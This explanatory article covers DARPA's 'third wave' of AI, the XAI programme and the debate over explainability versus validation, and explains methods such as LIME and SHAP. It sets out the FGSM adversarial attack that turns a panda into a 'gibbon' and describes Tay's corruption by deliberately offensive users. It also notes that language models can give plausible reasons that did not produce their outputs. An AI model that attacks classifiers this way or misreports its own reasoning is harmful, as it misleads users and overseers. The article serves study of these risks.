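# Explanation and adaptation to context as requirements for trustworthy AI in high-stakes settings

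## The "third wave" of AI and where the two requirements come from

Researchers, defence officials and lawmakers have proposed explanation and adaptation to context as conditions for trusting artificial intelligence (AI) where mistakes have serious consequences. An explanation is information given to a person about why a system produced a particular output or how it behaves in general. A system adapts to context when it adjusts its behaviour to a new situation, either by updating itself or by using information that someone supplies at the time. In 2016 and 2017, managers at the US defence research agency, DARPA (the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency), linked the two by describing a coming "third wave" of AI that would have both.

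A model is the part of an AI system that turns an input into an output, such as a photograph into the word "cat" or a loan application into a score. In machine learning, a training procedure sets the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, using a large set of examples called the training data, instead of people writing the model's rules by hand. Developers usually assume that later cases will resemble those examples. A distribution shift occurs when they differ, for example because a hospital has bought a new scanner or because snow covers the road. A high-stakes setting is a use in which a wrong output can seriously harm someone's health, liberty, livelihood or safety. Human oversight is a person's ability to understand, check and override an AI system's outputs.

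Neither requirement was new at DARPA. In *DARPA's Impact on Artificial Intelligence*, Fouse lists explaining the rationale for decisions and adapting to dynamic environments among the agency's long-standing aims for AI. The three-wave scheme added an explanation of why AI at the time could do so little of either.

### Rules, statistics, context

John Launchbury, a computer scientist, joined DARPA in 2014 and ran its Information Innovation Office from September 2015. In *The Trajectory of AI*, Launchbury (2023) recalls that he began speaking of three waves of AI in 2015, partly to put that office's research portfolio in context. So the scheme sorts a funder's projects as well as the history of a field. He set it out in *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*, a March 2017 article in Technica Curiosa.

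The first wave is handcrafted knowledge. Experts write down what they know as rules, and a computer works out what the rules imply for a given case. Launchbury's example is TurboTax, a program for preparing American tax returns. Tax lawyers and accountants turned the tax code into rules, which the program applies to a wage statement. Such a program reasons well over the facts it has, but it cannot learn and can barely perceive. Launchbury still considered the approach useful, and pointed to its recent success in finding software vulnerabilities at DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge.

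In 2004 DARPA invited self-driving cars to cross roughly 150 miles of desert in California and Nevada. None got further than eight miles, because their vision systems could not tell a shadow from a rock. A year later five cars completed the course. In *Powerful But Limited*, a set of slides from her time as DARPA's director, Arati Prabhakar credits this success to a probabilistic algorithm that learned the terrain from large amounts of sensor data.

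The second wave of AI, statistical learning, produced image, face and voice recognition. Its main tools are neural networks, which Launchbury calls "spreadsheets on steroids". Layers of arithmetic, perhaps twenty in his account, take in the numbers that make up a picture and pass their results forward. The calculations start out random, so the first answers are wrong. The training procedure compares each answer with the right one, adjusts the calculations a little, and repeats this 50,000 or 100,000 times. Launchbury also describes the process geometrically. Photographs of one face form a clump in a space with very many dimensions, tangled up with the clumps of other faces, and the layers stretch and squash the space until the clumps separate. The procedure only requires the clumps to be well separated, so a network can produce a right answer without containing a reason for it.

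For the third wave, contextual adaptation, Launchbury imagined systems that would build explanatory models of real-world phenomena over time, perceive the world in terms of those models, and reason with them. Here "model" means an internal description of how something works, rather than only a trained calculation, as in the second wave. Prabhakar described such systems more briefly as learning and reasoning "as they encounter new tasks and situations".

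In this scheme, explanation and adaptation both rely on the system's description of its subject. A system that contains a description of how cats are put together could cite it when a user wants reasons, and could apply it to a cat unlike any in its training data. This was a conjecture about how to build AI, and Launchbury labelled his picture of a third-wave system "idealized" and acknowledged that much work remained.

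### "Statistically impressive, but individually unreliable"

Launchbury argued for the third wave mostly through examples, and they differ a good deal in what they can support.

One is a photograph of a toddler, which a second-wave system captioned "A young boy is holding a baseball bat." He remarks that no human being would say that. Prabhakar, who used the same picture, credits the system to Andrej Karpathy and Li Fei-Fei, and sets the caption beside a correct one about a construction worker in an orange safety vest. Karpathy and Li's *Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions* (2014) gives some idea of how such errors arise. The model learned what words look like from whole images and whole sentences, and nobody marked which part of a picture went with which word. It once wrongly matched a phrase about three people to a box around two of them.

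Launchbury concluded from the caption that second-wave systems are "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable". A classifier that is right 99 times in 100 makes about 1,000 mistakes over 100,000 photographs, which is good enough for sorting holiday pictures. But someone looking at a single photograph cannot tell from the overall accuracy whether the classifier got it wrong, and as the toddler shows, the mistakes may include cases that a person would find easy. This matters in high-stakes settings, where each decision concerns an individual case. TechTalks' *Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* (2019), which draws on an interview with the manager of DARPA's explanation programme, gives the examples of a doctor and a judge, who each have one patient or defendant to decide about and need reasons.

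The panda is another kind of failure, because somebody engineered it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started from a photograph that an image-recognition network labelled correctly. For every number in the picture they calculated whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, and then moved it a tiny fixed distance in the harmful direction. In symbols, the change they added was

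η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the network's internal numbers, J the measure of error and ε the size of the step. They set ε at 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record. To the eye the two pictures are the same. A radiology overview, *Convolutional neural networks*, reprints the result: "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence before the change, "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent after it.

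Changes this small work because they add up. In a simple linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the alteration shifts the output by ε·m·n, where ε is the size of the change to each input. If a picture consists of 150,000 numbers and the average weight is 0.01, changing each number by 0.007 moves the output by 10.5, though no single change is visible. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness. They also found that including altered images in the training of a network that reads handwritten digits reduced its error rate on such images from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent, although its average confidence in the remaining mistakes was still 81.4 per cent.

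Goodfellow (2018) defines an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. The panda example is therefore good evidence of what an opponent can do to a classifier, which is of interest to a defence agency. It is weaker evidence about ordinary distribution shift, where nobody is searching for the worst possible change.

Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter, complicates the case for adaptation. It was supposed to learn from the people it talked with. Some of them deliberately sent it offensive messages, it began to produce offensive messages too, and Microsoft took it down after 24 hours. Launchbury concluded that "skewed training data creates maladaptation". Tay did adapt, quickly and by his account very successfully, but it had no way to separate what it should learn from what it should ignore. A requirement that AI adapt therefore needs some standard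 for good adaptation. Launchbury asked only for caution about the data that reach a system that keeps learning.

Launchbury's last two examples contrast second-wave systems with what should replace them. If a second-wave classifier could explain why it labeled a picture "cat", the explanation would be only that "cat" had the highest probability in its calculations. Launchbury would prefer an answer that mentions ears, paws and fur. In the second example, a second-wave system needs 50,000 or 100,000 samples to read handwriting well, while a child may need one or two. Launchbury described an alternative system that has a model of how the hand moves to form each digit, and compares a new scrawl with its models of a four and a nine. His description resembles Bayesian Program Learning, a 2015 method that DARPA was by then citing as a promising way to make models easier to explain. The method gave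 some support to the conjecture that one explanatory model could serve both purposes, at least for single written characters.

### The Explainable AI programme

DARPA had already begun to fund research on explanation. Its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, published on 10 August 2016, presented the problem as partly a result of AI's success. Early rule-based systems could print a trace of their inference steps, but they were too expensive to build and could not handle the complexity of the real world. Machine-learning systems then outperformed them but were harder to explain. The programme started in May 2017 and, according to Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, ran until 2021.

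The intended beneficiary was an end user, someone who depends on the output of a system they did not build. David Gunning's slides for prospective bidders, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), list six questions that such a user has and what the user of an explainable system should be able to say instead.

| The user's question | What the user should be able to say |
|---|---|
| "Why did you do that?" | "I understand why" |
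| "Why not something else?" | "I understand why not" |
| "When do you succeed?" | "I know when you succeed" |
| "When do you fail?" | "I know when you fail" |
| "When can I trust you?" | "I know when to trust you" |
| "How do I correct an error?" | "I know why you erred" |

The last pair does not match, because knowing why a system erred is not enough to know how to correct it. DARPA conceded in its call for proposals that correcting mistakes was beyond most machine-learning techniques of the time. The first two questions concern a single output. The next three concern the system's general behaviour, including in situations that have not yet come up. Here the programme touched on changing conditions, but it left people to do the adapting. DARPA wanted explanations to help intelligence analysts notice "model drift", the gradual loss of fit between a model and its data, and to help test operators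 judge an autonomous vehicle on missions its designers had not foreseen.

Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), describe three technical strategies:

- Deep explanation alters neural networks so that they learn features people can recognise, or trains a second network to put reasons into words. A team at the defence contractor Raytheon BBN matched individual units inside a network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that the system could justify the label "bicycle" by pointing to both.
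- Interpretable models are simple or structured enough for a person to follow the actual computation. Lists of if-then rules learned from data belong here, and so does Bayesian Program Learning.
- Model induction treats a finished model as a black box, varies its inputs, watches the outputs, and infers a simpler model that behaves approximately the same way.

In the call, DARPA also welcomed techniques that would use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. Researchers have worried ever since that a plausible account may have little to do with what produced the output. All three strategies were based on a chart that showed the most accurate techniques as the least explainable. DARPA marked the chart "notional", meaning that it plotted no measurements.

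Eleven teams built systems, on expected budgets of $800,000 to $2 million a year each. A twelfth team, at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, worked on the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory served as evaluator. Gunning and Aha insisted that explanations had to be judged by how people performed with them, not by inspecting the software. The plan therefore compared users who received explanations with three other groups, who used the same system without explanations, the same system with partial explanations, or a standard system that could not produce explanations. The experimenters were to measure users' satisfaction, understanding of the system, and performance on the task. They were also to measure whether people trusted the system when they should and doubted it when they should, so the programme was not simply an effort to make people trust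 AI more.

### AI Next

In September 2018 the agency's director, Steven Walker, announced a much larger effort called AI Next. DARPA (2018) put its cost at more than $2 billion over several years and listed the faults of second-wave systems: they need large amounts of good training data, do not adapt to changing conditions, offer limited performance guarantees and cannot explain their results. Walker argued that training had to "cover every eventuality", which was "not only costly, but ultimately impossible".

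The $2 billion covered both new and existing programmes, so it does not measure spending on the third wave. More than 20 programmes aimed to advance AI itself, while over 60 applied it to other problems, such as sharing radio spectrum. DARPA's deputy director, Peter Highnam, described three thrusts in DSIAC's *Algorithmic Warfare*, two of which concerned strengthening second-wave techniques and finding new uses for them. SAIL-ON, one of the programmes on adaptation, sought algorithms that could react to the unexpected, according to GovCIO Media's *DOD Wants Third-Wave AI Tech*.

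The name for the third wave changed during these years. Launchbury named it after adaptation, as did the announcement of AI Next. A month after that announcement, Highnam (2018), in *DARPA Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, gave each wave a verb: "describe" for the 1960s to the 1980s, "recognize" from the 1990s on, and "explain" for the wave then emerging. Under the scheme, explanation and adaptation would both come from the same explanatory models, so DARPA could use either name. DARPA's *AI Next Campaign* page now carries a notice that the programme is complete.

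### Language models and the 2017 scheme

The large language models that came to dominate AI after 2022, such as those behind ChatGPT, are second-wave technology by Launchbury's criteria because they are neural networks fitted statistically to vast amounts of data. They learn to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text, and developers then train them further to follow instructions and solve problems. Yet today's models do much of what Launchbury expected only from the third wave. Asked why a photographed animal is a cat, a model that accepts images will list the ears, fur and paws. Given an instruction, or one or two worked examples, a model can take up a new task with no change to its internal numbers. It also applies knowledge from one field to another and works through long arguments in ordinary language.

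Matt Turek, then deputy director of the office that Launchbury had run, discussed one possible reason in CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024). Some researchers contend that a system can keep improving at predicting the next token only by building an underlying model of the world. If they are right, something like Launchbury's explanatory models can emerge from statistical learning without being designed separately. Turek did not know how far this approach could go. He doubted that the methods of the time guaranteed human-level intelligence, and he expected better algorithms to be critical. Models have advanced a long way since that March 2024 discussion, through new training methods as well as greater scale. His office's goal was AI "that we can bet our lives on", and for that goal it matters where a model's reasons come from. A language model answers "Why did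 you do that?" the same way it generates any other text, and it can give a convincing reason even if that reason played no part in the original output.

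## The argument for requiring explanation and adaptation, and the objections

Launchbury's third wave was a conjecture about how to build AI. Whether AI must explain itself and adapt before people should trust it in high-stakes settings is a separate question, and someone could answer yes while expecting the technology to develop quite differently. The argument for both requirements runs roughly like this:

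1. **A person answers for the decision.** A doctor who uses AI to read a scan is still responsible for the diagnosis. This is a norm, so evidence cannot refute it.
2. **Average accuracy hides individual errors.** This was Launchbury's complaint about second-wave systems, and it is true of any average. A stated confidence in the individual output helps if the system is well calibrated, meaning that outputs with 80 per cent confidence turn out right about 80 per cent of the time.
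3. **That person can catch an error only by seeing the grounds for the output.** This is an empirical claim, and it could fail in two ways. A radiologist may catch the error by reading the scan herself, or may see the grounds and miss the error anyway.
4. **Conditions change after testing.** This too is empirical, and the answer varies. Human wrists look much the same from year to year, while fraudsters change their methods to get past the system that detects them.
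5. **So the system must explain itself and adapt.** The second half needs a further assumption, that the system itself should do the adapting. Its developers could retrain it instead, or its users could stop using it.

Highnam (2019) summarized DARPA's argument in *Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. Explanations would help users judge how much to trust a system in various situations, and learning during use would keep systems from "drifting out of sync with the world".

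Recent medical writing relies mostly on the claim about catching errors. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a June 2026 study of cardiovascular professionals, argues that because a flawed or misunderstood recommendation could lead to a death, professionals must be able to understand and verify the logic behind a prediction. In The Lancet the same month, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues questioned how much verification takes place. They wrote, as quoted in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), that human review of medical AI "often collapses into superficial reviews and cursory approvals". They blame time pressure, institutional constraints and automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine. If they are right, a doctor can be accountable for a decision without having really checked it, and an explanation adds to what a hurried doctor has to read.

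### Who needs the explanation

An overseer, such as the doctor in these examples, needs an explanation of the specific case before she acts on it, and the explanation must be short enough to read in the time available. It helps her catch errors only if she can tell explanations of wrong outputs from explanations of right ones, which she can't do if both seem equally sensible.

People affected by a decision want to know whether to contest it. US law requires lenders who refuse credit to say in simple terms which features of the application counted most. The rationale, according to Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, is that applicants can then challenge an inaccurate or illegal decision, or work out how to do better next time. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, reprint a car insurance example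 in which a driver learns that she would have qualified for the cheapest tier if she had done no more than 10 per cent of her driving at night. She can compare that with her own records without knowing anything about the model's internal numbers. Grant and colleagues note, however, that employers do not have to explain the logic of their hiring decisions to applicants, and arguably have no moral obligation to do so.

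Internal details matter a great deal to developers because they look for faults. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, give the example of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed, killing 189 people. Software that adjusted the aircraft's angle relied heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor malfunctioned, the software pushed the nose down. An engineer who wants to prevent another crash has to know about the single sensor. Saying that the system "believed" the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct it would leave this out. The example shows why developers need explanations of a system's design, but the software was conventional and engineers could read its design, so the crash is not evidence that opaque machine learning causes crashes.

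Developers can also use explanations before anyone is at risk. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) suggest that developers could discard a model before a clinical trial if its reasons are medically implausible.

### Proven accuracy as a substitute

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that medicine itself does not meet the standard that critics want to set for AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it works. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and why it works is still uncertain. Evidence that such treatments help justifies their use. Relying on theory has sometimes harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they reasoned that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return,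 until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Structural engineers can justify a bridge from theory because they know most of the relevant causes, but doctors usually do not. London called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", arguing that in a field like medicine a demand for explanation can lead to deaths by steering hospitals to less accurate models.

Under his demanding alternative, regulators would restrict each system to the specific tasks for which tests have proved its accuracy, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers would test it on data from varied settings and look for the circumstances in which it fails. Trials comparing the system with current practice would follow, then audits after deployment.

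London applied this to a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. Rich Caruana and colleagues had found that it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, because hospitals were sending them straight to intensive care and the extra care was saving them. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and correct the weight on asthma. London replied that the network correctly predicted who dies under usual care, which was all its data could show, and would mislead only a hospital that used it to decide who needs care in the first place. On this view, the remedy is to specify the use and test the network for it. The argument is persuasive but incomplete, because somebody has to notice that the two uses differ. An odd weight on asthma could reveal the difference. A trial in which the network decides on admissions could also reveal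 it, but at much greater risk to the participants with asthma.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam expressed a similar preference for rigorous validation in 2021, but for a different reason. They doubt that current methods supply the grounds for an output, whereas London doubts that doctors need them. They called current approaches to explainable AI a "false hope" for health care. According to Cinà and colleagues, the three argue that explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour but not make a decision about one patient, because the user often cannot tell whether an individual explanation is sensible and falls back on intuition. For example, if a heat map highlights a kidney on a scan, the doctor can recognise the kidney but cannot know whether the model responded to its shape.

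Others have described the same danger. Babic and colleagues, quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, say that after-the-fact rationalisations give people "ersatz understanding". *To explain or not to explain?*, a 2022 article on clinical decision support, warns that clinicians may mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi also worries that people trust explainable AI more even when it is less accurate.

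This objection concerns post hoc explanations, which are computed after training for models that people cannot read directly. It does not apply to Cynthia Rudin's proposal to use models that people can read from the start. Cinà and colleagues add that the objection applies mainly to images, where a single pixel means nothing by itself. Each entry in a health record has a clear meaning, so if an explanation singles out a patient's glucose and body mass index, a doctor may well be able to judge whether the prediction makes sense.

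They also reject the analogy with drugs, because they think complex AI is more like a radiography machine. Hospitals let only specialists operate radiography equipment because the machines can fail in ways that the operator has to control. They add that a hospital can demand both thorough testing and an explainable model. That point is fair only when the explainable model is about as accurate. When it is less accurate, London's question about the patients it misdiagnoses still needs an answer, and Cinà and colleagues would settle it case by case.

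### When the tested conditions no longer hold

Validation is evidence of how a system performs under the conditions in which it was tested. The arguments of London and of Ghassemi and colleagues are therefore strongest where conditions are stable, as when a fixed model reads one kind of scan from one kind of machine for a slowly changing population. In that setting, a good trial result probably predicts the model's performance on next month's patients better than any explanation could. Cinà and colleagues point out that AI may become less reliable when its input data change, and give this as one reason it needs more oversight than other medical interventions.

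A hospital could provide the extra oversight without explanations, by continuing to check outputs against what later happened to patients and retesting the system whenever the error rate rises. London's audits would do this. An explanation method may be a poor substitute for these checks, because it can also become unreliable under the new conditions. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review from April 2026, observes that people often turn to post hoc explanations to restore confidence when a model meets unstable data, although the explanations are also unstable and reflect the model's logic only to a limited degree.

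Monitoring also has gaps, and it can miss a rise in errors that affects only a small group. Suppose the error rate of a hospital's system doubles from 1 to 2 per cent. In 1,000 checked cases, the hospital would expect about 20 errors instead of 10, which is enough to raise suspicion. If the rate doubles only for a group that makes up 1 per cent of patients, the hospital must check about 100,000 patients to collect 1,000 cases from that group. Outcomes can also arrive late or never. A bank, for example, does not learn whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid.

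Grant and colleagues imagine an extreme version of the small group. A system for predicting reoffending rates anyone named Aloysius as an extremely high risk, whatever the other evidence. The name is so rare that the rule hardly affects the system's measured accuracy, but a court that used the system would wrong any Aloysius who came before it. Grant and colleagues compare this to a judge who decides on bail by tossing a coin, and who wrongs the defendant even if she is open about it. They argue that decision-makers owe people "due consideration" and so have a strong reason, though one that other reasons can outweigh, not to rely on systems whose rules they cannot know. An explanation of the system's general behaviour would probably also miss the Aloysius rule. To find it, someone would need either a model they could read in full or a reliable explanation of the individual output, and Ghassemi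 and colleagues say current methods cannot provide such an explanation.

So monitoring could give an overseer much of what they want from explanations, provided that outcomes are known quickly and the groups at risk are large. It is less useful to developers, because it shows them that something has gone wrong but not what. It offers very little to someone contesting a refusal. An applicant who suspects that the lender had the wrong income on file can't check this by learning that the model is 97 per cent accurate.

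### The double-standard objection

Zerilli and colleagues compare AI with the people whose decisions it supports or replaces. They favour some form of right to an explanation, but think that many proposals would require more of machines than is required of a judge or a loan officer. A loan officer may be swayed in the first few seconds by how well an applicant is dressed. A judge's use of discretion and her assessment of a witness's credibility are hard to appeal against. People often give rationalisations for their decisions, and may sincerely believe them.

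To decide what kind of explanation is enough, Zerilli and colleagues use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining behaviour through physics, through design, and through beliefs and desires. We can explain why Mary stays in on Saturday by saying that she overspent last week and is saving for a home, without describing her neurons. By analogy, they argue, an explanation of an AI system's decision should state which factors counted and how much, as in the insurance example, but need not describe the system's internal workings. They mainly criticise a House of Lords committee, which in 2018 found it unacceptable to deploy AI with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues think the standard should depend on the stakes, whether a human or a machine makes the decision.

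Some psychological research supports their diagnosis. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues trace the demand for transparent algorithms to a mistaken belief that we understand how other people decide. Transparency could still be a sound standard even if people demand it because of this mistake.

Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard because engineers can inspect and change an algorithm's design, which nobody can do with a brain. They argue that this greater control brings greater responsibility, so we should by default ask more of algorithms than of people. They accept that other considerations can override this default, for instance when the stricter standard would keep a powerful but opaque system out of a field where it could bring a breakthrough.

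Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants for the sake of argument that AI is as transparent as people are. But he argues that human opacity is stable and much the same from person to person, while AI systems develop quickly, from different data and with different goals. A prejudiced judge is fairly predictable, whereas an opaque system might develop new forms of discrimination and new ways of hiding them. Hill denies that he applies a double standard, because he would not entrust decisions to a new kind of human being who was equally unpredictable.

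Hill's reply seems to me stronger, but it depends on an empirical claim about how uniform human judgement is, and he offers no measurements to support it. His reply also supports closer scrutiny of AI but doesn't establish what kind. If the worry is unpredictability, extensive testing might reduce it as effectively as explanation would. Zerilli and colleagues accept that a higher standard would probably be justified once AI is significantly more accurate and less discriminatory than people, so their objection weakens as AI improves.

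### Adaptation undoes earlier checks

If a hospital validates a system in January and the system keeps learning from new patients, by June its doctors are relying on a model that nobody has tested. What the doctors have learned about the system may also be out of date. DARPA wanted users to be able to say "I know when you fail", but a radiologist who has learned that a system misses small fractures in children knows this about only one version. The next update may fix that fault and introduce another.

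Zerilli and colleagues liken software upgrades to the continuing education of professionals. The comparison is weakest on the retention of old skills, because a surgeon who attends a course does not normally forget how to operate, but a neural network that learns a new task can lose its ability at an old one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In 2017, DARPA announced its Lifelong Learning Machines programme, which aimed to develop machines that could learn during use without such forgetting. Highnam also expected the programme to yield ways of building limits into these systems.

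In the same testimony, he said that accrediting military software before deployment took a long time, but that automating the process now appeared possible. Conditions may change faster than approvers can work, and operators must then choose between an approved but outdated model and a current, unapproved one.

Developers can reduce the conflict by freezing the model between periodic updates and repeating the tests and checks of its explanations for each update. The system then adapts only as often as they can repeat that work. Alternatively, they can keep the model unchanged and let users supply new information with each case, as people do when they instruct a language model. The model in use is then the one that was tested, but its behaviour depends partly on information the testers never saw.

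## Explaining a finished model from the outside

The post hoc explanations that Ghassemi and colleagues doubted are popular because most of the methods work with any model, so a hospital or bank doesn't have to accept a less accurate model to get an explanation. But the explanation comes from a separate calculation, which can misrepresent how the model produced its output. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the output.

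A feature is one item of the input, such as an applicant's income, a word in a message or a pixel in a scan. Many post hoc methods assign each feature a number, called its attribution, for how much it contributed to a single output. Others look for a changed input that would have led to a different output, or for similar cases.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It imitates a complicated model with a very simple one, but only in the neighbourhood of one case. For a message that a classifier has labelled "atheism", the steps are:

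1. Split the message into parts that a person can recognise, here its words. For a photograph, the parts are patches of similar pixels.
2. Make thousands of variants by deleting words at random, or by greying out patches.
3. Run the classifier on every variant and record its output.
4. Give each variant a weight according to how close it is to the original, so that a message missing two words counts for more than one missing twenty.
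5. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, and allow it to use only a few words.

The weights in the linear model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME picks the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²,

where f is the original model, the sum runs over the variants z, and π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D from the original case x grows. With 5,000 variants, the calculation took a laptop under three seconds for a model made of 1,000 decision trees, and about ten minutes for a large image network. For one classifier that was 94 per cent accurate at telling atheist messages from Christian ones, LIME picked out "Posting" and "Host", words with no connection to either.

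LIME requires someone to choose how to represent the input and how wide a neighbourhood to use. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no selection of patches can explain the label, because the colour covers the whole image. The width σ sets the size of the neighbourhood, and if the model's output bends sharply within it, no linear model will fit. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that software can at least measure and report this misfit. The variants are also random, so two runs on the same case may produce different explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking this and other kinds of uncertainty.

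### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley, a game theorist, worked out in the 1950s how to divide the proceeds of a joint project fairly among people who contributed to it in different combinations. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated the features as the contributors and the model's output as the proceeds. Their method, SHAP, starts from the model's average output, when nothing is known about the case. It then reveals the features one at a time and notes how much each one moves the estimate. The size of the move depends on what was already known, so SHAP averages over every possible order:

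φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of feature i, n is the number of features, v(S) is the estimate when only the features in the set S are known, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i.

Suppose a lender's model estimates a loan applicant's risk of default at 10 per cent with no information about her, 30 per cent given only her late payments, 20 per cent given only her debt, and 60 per cent given both. The two features can be added in two orders, late payments first or debt first.

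| Order | Late payments add | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments first | 20 points (10 to 30) | 30 points (30 to 60) |
| Debt first | 40 points (20 to 60) | 10 points (10 to 20) |
| Average (Shapley value) | 30 points | 20 points |

The two values add up to 50 points, the full rise from 10 to 60 per cent. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that add up effects in this way, only Shapley values have three properties together: the attributions account for the whole output, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. They also showed that LIME yields Shapley values if it weights its variants by a particular formula instead of by distance.

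The applicant still can't tell from these numbers whether 60 per cent is right. The calculation would give the same result even if only 30 per cent of people like her actually defaulted, because it depends only on the model.

She also cannot tell from the Shapley values what to change. Her late payments have the larger value, but she cannot undo them. Paying off her debt could lower her risk below the 40 per cent that its value of 20 points suggests, because the 30 per cent for "late payments only" is an average over applicants with all sorts of debts. Suppose that a quarter of applicants have high debts, regardless of their payment record, and that the model gives people with late payments and low debts a risk of 20 per cent. The average is then a quarter of 60 plus three quarters of 20, which is 30, as in the example. Paying off the debt would lower her risk by 40 points, twice its Shapley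 value. If half of applicants have high debts, the same Shapley values are consistent with her risk falling to zero.

With 20 features there are more than a million sets S, so in practice SHAP estimates the values from samples. It also needs a definition of "knowing only late payments." One option is to fill in the missing features from applicants with similar payment records, but then a feature that the model ignores can get a large attribution, according to earlier work that Bilodeau and colleagues cite. The other option is to fill them in from any applicant, which can create impossible combinations, such as ten late payments for someone who has never had a loan.

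### Gradients and heat maps

Developers can use a neural network's internals, even if they cannot interpret them, to calculate the gradient, which is how much the output would change if one feature changed slightly. Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient of the error to alter a photograph of a panda so that a network labelled it "gibbon". Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), used the gradient of a label's score to draw a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a photograph that matter most to the label.

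Plain gradients fail where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the sole reason that the output is 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from a neutral baseline x′, such as an all-black image, to the actual input x:

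IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

F is the network's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the gradient is 1 along half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 along the other half, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1. As with Shapley values, the attributions add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline. The method needs 20 to 300 runs of the network.

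Two attribution methods can each account for the full change in a model's output and still divide it differently among the inputs. For example, a model might output the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients attributes the whole output to the first number, because it is always the smaller one along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each number half, since neither can raise the output alone. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". They had also argued that their method is the only one that meets a short list of reasonable requirements, but other researchers found counterexamples. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) gave four new lists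 of requirements, each of which only integrated gradients meets within a class of methods.

The attributions also depend on the choice of baseline. Because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, an all-black baseline gives every black pixel an attribution of zero, even if the network responded to a black mark in the image.

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works with larger regions. A late layer in an image network produces a set of small grids, perhaps 14 by 14, each recording where some pattern appears in the picture. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the label's score over each grid to measure how much that pattern matters, adds the grids together using these averages as weights, and keeps only the positive part. The result is a blurry heat map. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, it highlights the cat for the label "cat" and the dog for the label "dog", which several earlier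 methods could not do. Selvaraju and colleagues also introduced Guided Grad-CAM, which sharpens the heat map by multiplying it by the output of Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the saliency map that discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network.

### Counterfactuals and examples

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have got it with £45,000. To find such a case, they hold the model f fixed and search for the x′ that solves

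min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term penalises any x′ whose output is far from the desired output y′, and the second penalises distance from the real case x. The software keeps raising λ until the output is close enough to the target. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues recommend

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, a measure of how much feature k typically varies. This distance favours changing a few features and leaving the rest alone, so the result fits into a sentence.

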